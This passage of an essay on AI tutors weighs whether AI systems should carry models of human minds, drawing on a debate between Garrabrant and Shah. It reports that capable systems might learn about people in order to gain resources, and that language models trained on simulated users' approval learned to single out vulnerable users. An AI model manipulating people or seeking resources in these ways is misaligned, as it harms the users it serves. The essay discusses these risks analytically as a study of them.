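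Garrabrant replied that people often judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and that these judgements carry information about people even when the task is physics. Shah agreed and partly changed his mind. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people by ten for a physics system, though he admitted he had made that number up. For a sales or marketing system, it might add 1%, since the task already contains a lot of information about people.

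Neither of them discussed teaching, but Shah's scale applies well to it. The fractions drill belongs near physics, and the conversation about the survey belongs near sales. A physics system might avoid information about people by learning only from results, but a tutor cannot, because its results are changes in a person.

Garrabrant and Shah ended up disagreeing about where to put effort. Both thought a plan to build powerful AI without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted more people to work on it, because few did and no other plan satisfied him. Shah thought the alternatives were at least a hundred times more likely to work, though he did favour steering AI towards science and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

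He also warned that an extremely capable physics system might start to learn about people if doing so helped it get more resources. A fractions program with a fixed rule could never do this. It is hard to turn into a manipulator because it cannot learn and because nobody gave it a model of people. A more capable teacher might also lack that model but still be able to learn one.

### Language models and the choice that remains

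In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested making advanced AI less likely to develop models of humans "by default". They wrote that a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds seemed much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. AI companies have since built their best-known systems by training on human text. The change was already visible at the 2021 debate, where a listener remarked that people could make GPT write as almost any kind of person by describing that person in the prompt.

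As a result, a company that builds a tutor on a language model gets a human model along with the ability to use language, without deciding separately whether to include one. The same language model can discuss both fractions and the dental survey at no extra cost. This removes much of the financial reason to prefer hand-written rules. Some of it remains, because teachers still had to prepare solutions and hints for every problem that GPT Tutor used. Premise 4 is clearly false of such a tutor, because a new instruction can give it another purpose.

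Schools can still choose which lessons to give to such a system. They can also use a language model to write a tutoring program without letting the model talk to pupils. It could propose exercises, predict common mistakes and draft a reply to each one. A teacher would check them, and pupils would then use a program that only follows the finished rules. This could cut the hours of work considerably while keeping a model of the human mind out of the lesson. The teacher would have to check carefully, because any misleading reply they missed would stay in the program.

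A tutor could not teach the doubtful man this way, because it has to work out what he believes while talking to him. If the tutor is a language model, its makers should at least avoid training it to win his agreement or approval, since language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to identify which users were vulnerable. They could instead score it on whether he can later tell a sound survey from a flawed one. Even then, a tutor that had taught him honestly would still be able to talk him into believing a bad survey.
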